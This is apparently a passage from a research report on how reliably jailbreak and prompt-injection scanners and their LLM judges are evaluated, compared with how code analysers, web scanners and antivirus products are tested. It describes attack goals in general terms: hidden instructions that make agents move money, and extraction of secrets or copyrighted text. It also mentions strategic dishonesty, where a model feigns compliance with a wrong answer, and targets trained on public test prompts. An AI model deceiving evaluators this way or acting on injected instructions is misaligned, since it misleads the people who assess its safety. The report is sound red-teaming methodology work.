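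But the average errors make the evaluators look better than they are. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of the responses were completely harmless, and those are easy for good evaluators to score. On the remaining quarter, the StrongREJECT rubric was off by about 0.2, more than twice its overall error.

HarmBench's classifier came close to the StrongREJECT rubric even though it counts a model's failed attempts at a harmful task as successful attacks, so the two definitions probably gave different answers for few of these responses. On other requests, the two definitions lead to different conclusions. For most of HarmBench's harmful requests, Mazeika and colleagues found no link between a model's size and the success of attacks. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where they counted only actual reproduction, attacks succeeded more often on the largest models. They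 suspect that the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text. Counting only actual reproduction would therefore make a small model look safer than a large one, while counting attempts would give no reason to think it was.

The measured success rate also depends on how much of the response the evaluator reads. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens (word fragments) the target generates can change the success rate measured by phrase matching by up to 30%. They fixed the number at 512. JailbreakBench uses 150 by default, which may cut off an answer before it becomes harmful, or before it turns out to be nonsense, as in the Scots Gaelic case.

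### Criteria for each question

A general rubric leaves the judge to decide what a full answer to each harmful question would contain. Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and blamed much of the inconsistency between them on this. Their benchmark, GuidedBench, therefore has a marking scheme for each of its 200 questions. Each scheme lists the things a useful answer would have to name and the steps it would have to explain, with an average of 4.3 points per question. Six specialists in LLM safety reviewed the schemes. The judge only has to decide whether each point is present.

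On GuidedBench, an answer that contains two of four points scores 0.5, and the success rate is the average score over all questions. Claimed success rates on earlier benchmarks were above 90% for some attack methods, but the best of the ten tested on GuidedBench reached about 30%. Part of the drop comes from how answers are scored. If every response covered 30% of its points, the GuidedBench success rate would be 30%, while counting non-refusals would give 100%. The questions also differ, because GuidedBench excludes those that models answer without any jailbreak.

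Huang and colleagues also had three language models score the same responses. With the marking schemes, the variance between the models' scores was at least 76% lower than with other methods. That makes results easier to repeat, and the team argues that it allows cheaper judges. However, judges can agree and still be wrong if the marking scheme is bad. Somebody also has to write the schemes, which is a one-off job for a scanner with a fixed list of attack goals. A scanner such as Giskard, which generates new requirements for each target, would need new schemes every time.

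Evaluators published since then automatically break the judgment into smaller steps. JADES splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response relevant to each, scores them and adds up the scores. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a response before judging them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested both and four older evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. All the evaluators that need a general-purpose judge used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen model, so the differences in their results come mainly from the methods.

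JADES was the most accurate, at 92.3% on one set and 95.2% on the other. StrongREJECT followed with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier, unchanged since 2024, was third on both sets and reached 88.3% on the first. The judges from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, a similar benchmark, both give a single overall verdict and were clearly less accurate.

*JailMeter* (2026) reported 97.3% accuracy for its method on its own labelled set. In Mu's test on that set, no evaluator exceeded 95.2%, and JailMeter ranked below JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. The change of judge model may explain some of the drop, but the drop is also a reason to discount accuracy figures from an evaluator's own developers. JADES's result on the first set calls for the same caution because its developers built that set, though JADES also ranked first on JailMeter's.

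Mu's study is limited because it is the work of one independent researcher, both sets are in English, and the responses come from older models such as Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy also overstates how well judges perform on JailMeter's set, where only 73 of 330 attacks succeeded. JailbreakBench's judge, for example, was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

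None of these methods settles how to judge an answer that is convincing but wrong. The cinema assistant's false code would probably get a high StrongREJECT score, because it is specific and sounds right. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evaluator, SEAV, that checks correctness directly. It divides a response into ordered steps and uses search results to verify them. On a test set built around strategic dishonesty, where a model appears to comply but gives a bad answer, SEAV cut the false-positive rate by 14.9 percentage points. It reclassified as failures many responses that earlier methods had counted as successful jailbreaks.

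HarmBench would deliberately count many of those responses as successes. SEAV's definition is better for estimating present harm, but HarmBench's seems better for testing safeguards, because a wrong answer may become a right one when the developer installs a more capable model. A standard could allow either definition, but a success rate reported without its definition could refer to either one.

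### How far LLM judges can be trusted

Judges given the same task can reach very different results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses from HarmBench. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the successful attacks, and the human majority agreed with 83.5% of the successes it reported. Three general-purpose LLM judges caught between 6% and 65%, although the human majority agreed with most of the successes they reported. If half of all attacks worked, the classifier would report a success rate of about 58%, and the weakest LLM judge would report less than 4%.

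A judge that made the same proportion of errors on every target could still rank the targets correctly, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the ranking depends on the judge. In one published attack study, a rule-based evaluator gave success rates of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so the two disagreed about which model was safer. In another study, phrase matching found no successes for one attack on any model, while a different judge put its success rate as high as 43% on GPT models.

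Judges also seem to do worse on attacks and targets unlike those their developers had in mind. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on HarmBench's own material and 88.3% on the first of Mu's sets, but only 78.3% in JailbreakBench. The last figure is low mainly because Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and the classifier marked many of them as jailbreaks. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge's reliability depends on the dataset, how the target responds and the outputs an attack produces. Its researchers ran their own small agreement study before choosing a judge.

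*The Great Pretender* (2026) gives a second-hand account of the most pessimistic result, in which Schwinn and colleagues found that LLM judges faced with adversarial attacks did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. This is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 95% in Mu's tests unless the material was very different. Both results may be correct for their own data, in which case an accuracy figure means little without a description of the responses the judge was tested on.

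Judges are also sensitive to wording. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* and *Style Over Substance* (2026) both report that changes in presentation can reverse a judge's verdict while the harmful content stays the same. Erez and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this problem, by Eiras and colleagues (2025) and by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025). The problem affects ordinary scans as well as deliberate deception, because models differ in style. A target that habitually adds polite caveats may get a better score than a blunt one that gives the same information.

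Language models used as judges sometimes refuse to label harmful material. Chao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B often refused, and that the larger Llama-3-70B needed specially written instructions. Huang and colleagues avoided models with strict safety filters because refusals left gaps in their data, and Mu used a version of Qwen without such restrictions. A scanner that relies on a commercial model as its judge could lose labels if the provider tightened its filters.

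An update to the judge could change a scan's results. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) counts each combination of a language model and a set of instructions as a separate judge, and selects 37 models and five types of instructions to combine. By that definition, a scanner gets a new judge whenever the provider replaces the model, even if the scanner's version number stays the same.

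Erez and colleagues tried several judge models on the same garak responses, which gives some idea of the possible effect. Switching from GPT-4o to Grok-4.1 raised agreement with their verifier from 61% to 79% for attacks that seek memorised passages, but lowered it from 85% to 75% for TAP, the automatically refined jailbreaks. An update within one model family would probably have a smaller effect, but it could also raise agreement in one category and lower it in another.

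Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 agreed with the reference labels about equally often (90.7% and 90.3% of the time), but Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as their judge because anyone can keep a copy of an open model, while OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4. Even a frozen judge may give different labels on repeated runs if its settings allow randomness, an effect that *The Great Pretender* examines. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, therefore lists consistency as a measure of a judge, alongside cost and disagreement with people.

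### When people disagree

Every accuracy figure so far depends on human labels, and people don't always agree. The three experts in JailbreakBench agreed about 95% of the time. If that figure is an average across pairs of experts, they split two to one on about 7.5% of responses. A typical expert was outvoted in a third of those splits, and so matched the majority vote roughly 97% or 98% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the best automated judge. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because their own votes counted towards the majority, but the automated judges still had room to improve.

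Agreement is lower when people have more labels to choose from. For the first of Mu's sets, three people marked each response as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.823, which is good but still leaves a fair number of disputed cases. Mu then counted partial successes as successes to get a binary label. Counting them as failures would have been just as easy to justify, and would have changed both the true success rate and every evaluator's score.

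*AttackEval* (2024) graded responses on four levels, from full refusal to full compliance, and reported that people who reviewed a sample of GPT-4's verdicts found all of them correct. Experts who label the same material separately don't reach 100% agreement, so the result is probably due partly to the review method, since it is easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach the same one independently.

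Some responses also seem to be difficult for any evaluator. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second HarmBench classifier from a different base model. The main classifier made 41 errors on the labelled responses and the second made 51, with 26 errors in common. If the errors had been independent, only three or four would have coincided. Both classifiers were trained partly on the same GPT-4 labels, so some of the shared errors may come from those labels, but ambiguous responses are probably part of the explanation.

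When evaluators disagree about whether an attack succeeded, researchers usually take a majority vote or remove the case, as Brokman and colleagues did. A majority vote makes a two-to-one split look as certain as a unanimous decision, and removing the disputed cases makes the test easier than a real scan.

A standard could instead allow a third label, "indeterminate", for responses where there isn't enough evidence to decide whether the attack succeeded, either because the experts remain split after discussion or because the label depends on something nobody has checked, such as whether a piece of code runs. This label should be kept separate from partial success, since three people can agree completely that a response answers half the question, and a marking scheme like GuidedBench's can record that.

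A scan report that labels some attacks indeterminate can still give readers the success rate they want, but as a range. If 20 of 100 attacks succeeded, 70 failed and 10 were indeterminate, the success rate is between 20% and 30%. Forcing each of those 10 into "succeeded" or "failed" would give a single figure in that range, but readers wouldn't know that it depended on how someone had classified them.

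A more serious danger is that a scanner's maker could use the "indeterminate" label to hide weaknesses. An evaluator that applied it to every difficult response would look very accurate on the rest. A test can guard against this if human experts also use the label on the reference set. The evaluator would then lose marks for avoiding a decision where the experts agreed, as well as for deciding wrongly. On balance, the third label seems worth having, at least in the reference set, because forcing experts to choose between the other two would make every accuracy figure based on their labels partly arbitrary.

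### Attacks whose success a program can check

For some attacks, testers can check success without interpreting the response. They can plant a secret string in the application's instructions and search the output for it. If the attack is meant to make an agent delete a file or call a forbidden tool, a program can compare the files before and after the attack, or read the tool log.

AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, applies this idea to agents. It gives the agent simulated tools, such as an email account and a bank account, and hides malicious instructions in the data that the agent reads. After each run, a program inspects the simulated environment, rather than the agent's description of what it did, to see whether the attack achieved its goal, such as sending money to the wrong account. In the cinema example, such a check would look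 up the price of the booking and ignore the assistant's claim to have reduced it.

HarmBench uses a mechanical check for its 100 copyright requests. It compares digital fingerprints of short passages in the response with fingerprints of the original work, using a method that tolerates small differences. Mazeika and colleagues chose this method because no judge could reliably distinguish a failed attempt to reproduce a song from a new song in the same style. The resulting definition of success is stricter because attempts don't count, which is partly why success rates are lower in this category than in the others.

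Mechanical checks can still be wrong. A search for a planted password will miss a response that spells it backwards or gives only the first half. A string search may also raise a false alarm if the target quotes the string while refusing to act on it. Checks on actions avoid most of these problems, but someone has to decide beforehand which actions are forbidden. A payment that is harmless in one task may be the attacker's goal in another. The tester also needs access to logs, files or accounts, and an outsider who scans a chatbot through its public web page usually has only the text of its replies.

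The 22 garak categories that Erez and colleagues examined in detail give a rough estimate of how much of a scanner's work such checks could cover. In nine of them, the attacker wants something that a program could in principle look for, such as a known string, a memorised passage, terminal control codes, web code that would run in a browser, or the name of a software package that doesn't exist. Judging the other 13, which include role-play jailbreaks, malware requests and false claims, takes at least some interpretation.

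The two groups give very different results for garak's default evaluators, which are mostly rules:

| Type of category | Number | Default evaluators | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program could look for the result | 9 | 84% | 86% |
| Someone has to interpret the response | 13 | 64% | 91% |

The percentages are average agreement with the study's verifier. Nearly all of the LLM judge's advantage comes from the categories that need interpretation. In the other nine, it leads by about two percentage points, and even that lead is doubtful because the verifier made several of its known mistakes in two of those nine, Encoding and ANSI Escape. For attacks that don't need interpretation, improving the rules may be more worthwhile than paying for an LLM judge.

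A rule can be unreliable even when there is a fixed thing to look for. Garak's default evaluators agreed with the verifier only 64% of the time on cross-site scripting, where the attacker wants the target to output web code that could, for example, send data elsewhere. Text that resembles such code may do nothing in a browser. Loading the response in an isolated browser and watching for the outgoing request would be more reliable.

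The share of attacks that can be checked mechanically depends heavily on the scanner. In HarmBench it is 100 of 510 requests, or about a fifth. In a scanner for agents it could be most of them, because the attacks are meant to cause actions, which leave records. For the content-related jailbreaks that make up much of a scanner like garak, a standard will have to specify a definition of success, written criteria and a set of human labels, some of which will remain in dispute.

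## How have other security testing tools been tested and certified?

Buyers of earlier security tools also wanted to know which ones worked, and a US government agency, an open-source project, an antivirus publication and the payment card industry each produced a different kind of test. Several problems with these tests, such as disputed labels and products tuned to public test cases, are likely to recur with LLM scanners.

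### NIST's specification for source-code analysers

A source-code analyser reads a program's code without running it and reports passages that an attacker might exploit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs SAMATE, a project sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security to measure how well these tools work.

*Source Code Security Analysis Tool Functional Specification Version 1.1* (Black, Kass and colleagues, 2011), written for SAMATE, sets six mandatory requirements for analysers. An analyser must find every class of weakness on a list, find them even when complicated code surrounds them, report them in text, name the class, give the file and line number, and have "an acceptably low false positive rate". The list includes hard-coded passwords and SQL injection, where an application passes a user's input to its database as part of a command.

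To be listed, a weakness had to be common in existing software, fairly easy to exploit and already detectable by the tools available at the time. The last condition made the specification achievable, but it also meant that no tool could be penalised for missing a weakness that every tool missed.

*Source Code Security Analysis Tool Test Plan Version 1.1* (Koo, Gaucher and colleagues, 2011) turned the requirements into nine public test suites, three each for C, C++ and Java. For each language, one suite contains small programs with a planted weakness, and another has programs with the weakness fixed, to catch false alarms. The third checks whether users can switch off warnings they have already dealt with. Toolmakers and users run the suites themselves.

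Neither document gives a number for "acceptably low", so users must decide whether an analyser has passed. Black and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the false positives divided by all positives, true and false. But Koo and colleagues measure false alarms on the fixed programs, where there are no true positives, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 100%. A tester presumably has to add the true positives from the first suite to get a sensible figure.

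### Planted bugs and real bugs

The National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software built a much larger test suite called Juliet. The first version had about 60,000 small artificial programs covering 177 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. NIST distributes Juliet through its Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), an online collection of test programs.

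Juliet comes with a list of its planted bugs, so a script can do most of the scoring, but the list has needed several corrections. Version 1.2 fixed several errors and version 1.3 fixed many more, but NIST's team then found new errors in version 1.3 (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023, *SATE VI Report*). The developers of the Frama-C analyser (2018) also patched the test suites before publishing their results.

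Since 2008, NIST has held six Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE). NIST prepares the test programs, toolmakers run their own products on them and send back the output, and NIST's analysts check the warnings. Everyone then discusses the results at a workshop. Seventeen toolmakers or tools took part in the sixth round.

The first round used real open-source programs, and nobody knew where all their weaknesses were, so the evaluators had to judge the tools' warnings by hand. One of them, Steven Christey of the research organisation MITRE, wrote afterwards that the human analysis was "neither reliable nor repeatable". In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Christey (2008) added that the purpose had been to learn how tools could be evaluated, not to evaluate them. Later rounds used random samples of warnings, programs with publicly known vulnerabilities, and Juliet.

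Delaitre and colleagues explain that none of these was enough because a good test suite needs realistic code, a full list of the bugs in it, and enough bugs for meaningful statistics. Large real programs have plenty of bugs, but nobody has a full list of them. Publicly known vulnerabilities are real and documented, but any one program has too few. Synthetic programs like Juliet's are numerous and documented, but much simpler than real software.

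For the sixth round, NIST tried to get all three properties by planting bugs in real programs. One was Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. An old version had 49 known real bugs, and the team added 26 of its own. Eleven tools analysed it, and eight found at least one bug:

| Tool (NIST's alias) | Real bugs found, of 49 | Planted bugs found, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 9 (18%) | 8 (31%) |
| B | 8 (16%) | 5 (19%) |
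| D | 5 (10%) | 8 (31%) |
| K | 5 (10%) | 3 (12%) |
| E | 3 (6%) | 9 (35%) |
| H | 3 (6%) | 9 (35%) |
| F | 1 (2%) | 11 (42%) |
| G | 0 (0%) | 8 (31%) |
| Average | 9% | 29% |

(The report also has a table with different planted-bug figures for some tools, but only the percentages used here agree with each tool's total.)

The tools found planted bugs about three times as often as real ones. The difference would be larger if the test had left out nine planted bugs that followed a pattern the team later judged almost impossible to detect by reading code. Without those nine, the tools would have found about 45% of planted bugs on average.

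The tools also ranked differently on planted and real bugs. Tool F found the most planted bugs but only one real bug, while Tools B and K did well on real bugs and came last on planted ones. The counts are small, so the exact order means little, but a buyer who chose a tool by its score on planted bugs could easily have picked one of the worst at finding real ones. Delaitre and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the planted bugs being simpler.

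NIST also calculated a "discrimination rate", which counts a bug as found only if the tool reports the flawed version and not the fixed one. In DSpace, a program for running online archives, Tool P reported all 30 cross-site scripting bugs, a sensitivity of 100%. But it also reported 26 of the 30 repaired versions, so its discrimination rate was 13%. Tool O found 26 of the bugs and raised no false alarms on their repaired versions, so it scored 87% on both measures.

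This method depends on pairing the flawed and repaired versions carefully. The team planted SQL injection bugs in another program, Sakai, by replacing a safe database function with an unsafe one. A tool could therefore get full marks by flagging every use of the unsafe function, without checking whether an attacker's input could reach it. Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the repaired version should have kept the unsafe function and filtered the input.

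SATE's main track has no pass mark. NIST replaces the tools' names with aliases and warns readers not to use the results to rate or choose products. Even so, several toolmakers told NIST informally that customers had demanded they take part.

A separate track did set a standard, for tools whose makers claim that every finding is correct. A tool had to give a definite answer for at least 75% of the relevant places in the code, and one wrong answer would disqualify it. The first comparison with Juliet's list nearly always produced thousands of mismatches, which the team had to investigate. A mismatch did not automatically disqualify a tool if it came from a different but reasonable assumption about how the code would run. The team never counted the relevant places, so it could not tell whether any tool met the 75% requirement. A press release on PresseBox nevertheless listed that requirement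 among the criteria and announced that the analyser Astrée satisfied them.

All this took a long time. Toolmakers ran their products in 2018 and 2019, and the full report came out in 2023.

### The OWASP Benchmark and its public answers

The OWASP Benchmark gives toolmakers a single score they can advertise, which SATE avoids doing. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security tools and guidance. Its benchmark began in 2015, according to Secodis, and is a working web application made up of test cases. Tools can scan its code or attack it while it runs. An early version had more than 21,000 cases, and the current one has almost 3,000.

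Each case contains either one real weakness or a decoy that only looks like one. OWASP publishes the right answers in a file and provides programs that score the output of dozens of tools. The score is

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index, multiplied by 100. In the example that OWASP gives, a tool with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5% scores 93. On 1,000 real weaknesses and 1,000 decoys, that tool would find 980 of the weaknesses and wrongly report 50 of the decoys. A tool that reports everything scores zero, and so does one that reports nothing or guesses at random. Plain accuracy lacks this property, as the first section's example showed.

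Youden's index also has a direct meaning for LLM scanners. The earlier formula for the reported attack success rate can be rewritten as

$$ASR = (1 - \text{specificity}) + p \cdot J,$$

where $p$ is the true success rate. $J$ is therefore the share of any real change in security that shows up in the report. In the first section's example, $J$ is 0.6, so when the true rate fell by 18 points, the reported rate fell by only 10.8.

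However, very different tools can get the same score. ShiftLeft reported that its analyser found 100% of the benchmark's weaknesses with 25% false positives, for a score of 75. A tool that found 75% with no false positives would also score 75. In an application with 100 real weaknesses and 9,900 harmless places that resemble them, the first tool would report all 100 weaknesses along with 2,475 false alarms, while the second would report only 75 weaknesses. Microsoft's refusal check and direct judge would score 67 and 62 on this scale, despite a 23-point gap between the attack success rates they would report. Delaitre and colleagues object to F1 for the same reason and prefer to report two separate measures.

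A benchmark with few decoys can also make false alarms look less serious than they are. On the same application, OWASP's example tool, which has a false-positive rate of 5%, would find 98 real weaknesses and raise 495 false alarms. The false-positive rate is still 5% under OWASP's definition, which divides false alarms by the number of harmless cases, but it is 83% under the NIST specification's definition, which divides them by everything the tool reported. The tool would therefore pass a requirement for "a false-positive rate below 10%" under OWASP's definition and fail it under the NIST specification's.

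Several companies now report perfect results. Datadog announced 100% accuracy for a product that watches the application from inside as it runs. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* also claims a perfect score and puts it at almost three times the average for commercial tools, which implies an average of about 35. Neither announcement indicates that the company tuned its product to the test, and watching an application from inside is a real advantage. But any toolmaker can read the answers and adjust its rules to match, so a perfect score on this benchmark can't show how well a product would do on unfamiliar code.

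In *Takeaways from building a SAST product*, a post on its forum, SonarSource disputes many of the benchmark's labels for path traversal, where an attacker gets an application to open a file it shouldn't. In 78% of those cases, the benchmark treats creating an object that refers to a file as a weakness, but SonarSource considers this harmless until the program reads or writes the file. The company discarded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases, almost a quarter, and gave its product a score of 84 on the rest.

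SonarSource may well be right about file objects, but a tool maker that chooses which test cases count will almost inevitably improve its own score. If it keeps the disputed cases, it must either lose points or report things it believes are harmless. An independent group needs to settle such disputes and publish its reasons.

The Web Application Security Consortium took another approach in 2009 with its Web Application Security Scanner Evaluation Criteria (WASSEC). CGISecurity's *Announcing the Web Application Security Scanner Evaluation Criteria v1* (2009) describes it as a vendor-neutral list of features that buyers should consider. These include how a scanner finds an application's pages, how it stays logged in, what it tests for and what it reports. A project member explained on the blog of Watchfire (2009), a scanner company, that different users will weigh the features differently.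 WASSEC has no overall pass mark, and users have to do the evaluation themselves.

NIST's companion specification for web scanners (NIST, 2021) does almost the opposite, considering only whether a tool detects vulnerabilities and leaving out features such as authentication and page parsing. But a scanner with excellent detection rules finds nothing on pages it can't reach, just as an LLM scanner that can't hold a long conversation will miss attacks that need one. *An empirical comparison of commercial and open source web vulnerability scanners* combined the two approaches, rating eight scanners with both WASSEC and detection measures. It found the commercial products effective, but some free ones, such as OWASP's ZAP, also did well.

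### Antivirus products: pass marks and rules for testers

Virus Bulletin, a publication and testing laboratory, has certified antivirus products under the name VB100 for more than 25 years. Developers submit their products, and the laboratory tests each one on a set of malicious files and a set of clean files.

Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* explains that, to pass, a product originally had to detect everything on the WildList, a list of malware known to be in circulation, and raise no false alarms on the clean files. eWeek reported that Virus Bulletin's reviewer found a McAfee product's detection rates "dependably excellent", but that the product failed because of a single sample.

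Virus Bulletin has since relaxed the rule at least twice:

| VB100 rule | Malware a product may miss | Clean files it may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None |
| Version 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Current | 25% | 0.05% |

Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* explains that the first change was made to better reflect real use. An all-or-nothing rule also gives too much weight to chance, since a product that misses one file in a thousand may pass or fail depending on which files the laboratory uses.

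A pass mark means little without a description of the test material. The required detection rate fell from 100% to 75%, but the two figures refer to different test sets. The WildList, used for the 100% requirement, was public, so developers could check their products against it before the test. Even so, Global Security Mag's *A third of anti-malware products fail to secure Vista Business Edition* reported that a third of products failed one round. The current set, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs*, comes mainly from threats the laboratory has recently encountered, so detecting 75% of them may be harder than it sounds.

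The limit on false alarms has stayed extremely strict because an ordinary computer holds many thousands of clean files, and wrongly blocking one can break a program that someone needs. None of the LLM evaluators discussed so far comes close to meeting that limit. Microsoft's refusal check wrongly flags 28% of failed attacks, more than 500 times the VB100 limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because a false alarm in a scan report wastes an engineer's time but doesn't stop a computer from working.

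Showing that an LLM evaluator met such a limit would also take a lot of work. A tester needs about 6,000 clean cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.05%. A laboratory can easily collect 6,000 harmless files, but Microsoft's graded set for PyRIT appears to contain only 395 responses, each of which needed human graders.

VB100 certification covers only a product's ability to recognise common Windows malware from the file itself, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*. A product may fail one scheduled test and remain certified if it passes the next. An earlier edition of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* warned that the test was not suitable for judging a product's full protection in real use or for comparing products. Buyers want to do both, and a columnist in eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* complained that VB100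 certification didn't help him decide which product to recommend.

Vendors and testers have also argued about how tests are run. A vendor whose product does badly can object that some of the malware samples were harmless, that the tester used the wrong settings, or that the product had no access to its online services. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, exists largely to deal with such arguments. eWeek reported that its first set of principles required testers to check that their samples were malicious and to be open about their methods.

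AMTSO's members approved a draft of a formal standard in May 2017. Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, linked the work to several recent controversies over published tests but did not name them. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers the conduct of tests, including how testers and vendors should behave towards each other, but not the quality of products. According to the abstract of the 2017 draft, it specifies what information the two sides have to exchange and how, in both public and private tests. AMTSO also provides a template for the tester's plan and publishes details of the tests that follow the standard.

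Agreed procedures can make a test fairer without making it harder, because a tester could follow the protocol perfectly and still use easy samples. Letting vendors help write the rules for testing their own products also creates some tension. That problem would be greater for LLM scanning because OpenAI owns Promptfoo.

AMTSO ran into another problem that matters for LLM scanners when antivirus products began to rely on their makers' servers. Earlier products were self-contained, so a tester could install several on identical machines and repeat the test later. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) states that testers can't "freeze" the newer products, because the online part is outside their control. Two products tested one after the other may not face the same conditions, and nobody can rerun the test exactly.

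More realistic tests can be harder to repeat. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) recommends exposing a computer to a live threat, for example by trying to run the malware, because this is closer to what happens to a victim than scanning a stored file. But live malware may behave differently from one run to the next, particularly if it depends on an attacker's server that has disappeared.

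### The payment card industry's approved scanners

The tests described so far are all voluntary, but the payment card industry requires businesses to use a scanner that has passed a test.

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) maintains PCI DSS, a security standard for organisations that handle card payments. PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) explains that, under Requirement 11.3.2, an organisation must have evidence of a passing scan of its internet-facing systems by an Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) at least once every three months.

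An ASV is a company together with its scanning tools and services, which the council calls its "scan solution". To become one, a company registers with the council, submits its business licence and proof of insurance, pays a fee and signs a test agreement. Its scan solution must then pass a test by the ASV Validation Lab, as described in PCI SSC's *Become an ASV*. The company appears on the public list only after the council has approved the solution. The company must then be re-approved every year, according to PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendors*.

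Staff also take a test, which PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) Qualification* describes as a closed-book exam with 50 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 75%. Candidates who fail may retake it once, within 30 days. Testing staff seems sensible because they set up scans and handle disputes over the results. However, the exam doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the scanner finds.

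The programme's main strength is that merchants must get their scans from vendors that have passed its test. Merchants therefore don't have to know how to evaluate a scanner, and vendors have a commercial reason to submit to testing. Neither OWASP nor NIST offers toolmakers a comparable incentive.

The council states that approval indicates "only" that the vendor has met the requirements for this kind of scanning. The list shows merchants which vendors passed, but not how easily. The yearly laboratory test also may not reflect the scans merchants rely on during the rest of the year, because a vendor could use more careful settings for the laboratory than for a customer.

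Incentives are a more serious weakness. The merchant chooses the vendor and wants to pass, so it has reason to prefer a scanner that reports fewer problems. An approved vendor that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to do only enough to pass the yearly test. The same would happen if a regulation required companies to show a low attack success rate from a scanner of their choice. The gap between garak's and Giskard's jailbreak results for GPT-4o in the first Fujitsu study suggests how much a company could lower its reported rate by switching scanners.

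### What carries over to LLM scanners

Testers can label code flaws and malware more reliably than most attacks on language models. For almost all the Wireshark bugs, NIST had an input that triggered the bug, which proves that the bug exists even if an analyst disagrees. There is no such proof that an attack succeeded when the model only half answers a harmful question. The difference is one of degree, as SonarSource's objections and the errors in Juliet show. It nearly disappears for attacks whose result a program can check.

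The older tests also treat a flaw as either present or absent. A vulnerable line of code is vulnerable every time the program runs in the same conditions, but the same prompt may succeed against a model on only three attempts out of ten. If the attempts are independent and the evaluator makes no mistakes, a scanner that tries once would miss that weakness 70% of the time, while one that tries ten times, as garak does by default, would miss it about 3% of the time. To judge whether a scanner should have found the weakness, a tester therefore needs to know how often the attack works and how many attempts the scanner made.

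AMTSO's problem with products that nobody can hold at a fixed version is worse in an LLM scan, because the target, the attack-writing model and the judge may all run on third-party servers. A tester can avoid this by running open models on its own machines, but the result then applies to that set-up and not necessarily to the commercial service that customers use.

These problems affect the parts of a scanner differently:

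| What the older tests rely on | Testing an evaluator on stored responses | Testing a whole scanner on a running target |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answers | Available for most responses, with some disputes | Firm where a program can check the result, otherwise open to interpretation |
| Test material that stays the same | Yes | Only if the tester controls the target |
| The same result when repeated | Yes for rules, mostly for a frozen judge | Only as an average over many attempts |
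| Matched flawed and repaired cases | Possible, with pairs of similar responses | Possible for many application flaws, difficult for a model's training |
| Large numbers of harmless cases | Costly, because people have to label them | Costly, because each attempt uses computing time and needs a label |

An evaluator that labels stored responses is much like an antivirus product that scans stored files. It would therefore suit VB100's format, which has two sets of cases and separate limits for misses and false alarms, even if the limits had to be far looser. Testing a complete scanner is more like AMTSO's tests with live threats, which are more realistic but harder to repeat.

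NIST's matched pairs seem the most useful idea for complete scanners. Suppose an assistant can leak a customer's address because it has access to a database it doesn't need. The tester creates a second version by removing that access and changing nothing else. A scanner that reports the leak in both versions has made the same mistake as Tool P. Pairs are much harder to make when the weakness is in the model itself, because developers can't fix a jailbreak by changing one line. Further training might stop the jailbreak, but it could also change how the model responds to hundreds of other prompts, so the two versions would differ in more than one respect.

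Wireshark's results are a reason to be cautious about planted weaknesses in general. An assistant that reveals a password whenever someone asks politely would be easy to build and scan, but the scanners that did best on it might do badly on real products. Whoever builds the test targets would have to compare scanners' results on planted weaknesses with their results on real ones, as NIST did.

Public test cases are riskier for LLM scanners than for code analysers. A toolmaker can tune an analyser to the OWASP Benchmark, but the benchmark's own code stays the same. If attack prompts and their labels are public, the scanner's maker can train its evaluator on the labels, and the target's developer can also train its model to refuse the prompts. Both the scanner and the target would then perform better on the test than on new attacks.

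The card industry's arrangement would be the easiest to adapt to LLM security scanners because it concerns institutions more than technology. A rule requires the scan, an independent laboratory tests the scanner, and approval expires after a year. But a year is a long time for this software. A certificate issued in March 2026 for the version of garak in the second Fujitsu study would still have been valid in October, although newer versions had replaced it by then.

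## What would a standard test suite for scanners have to contain?

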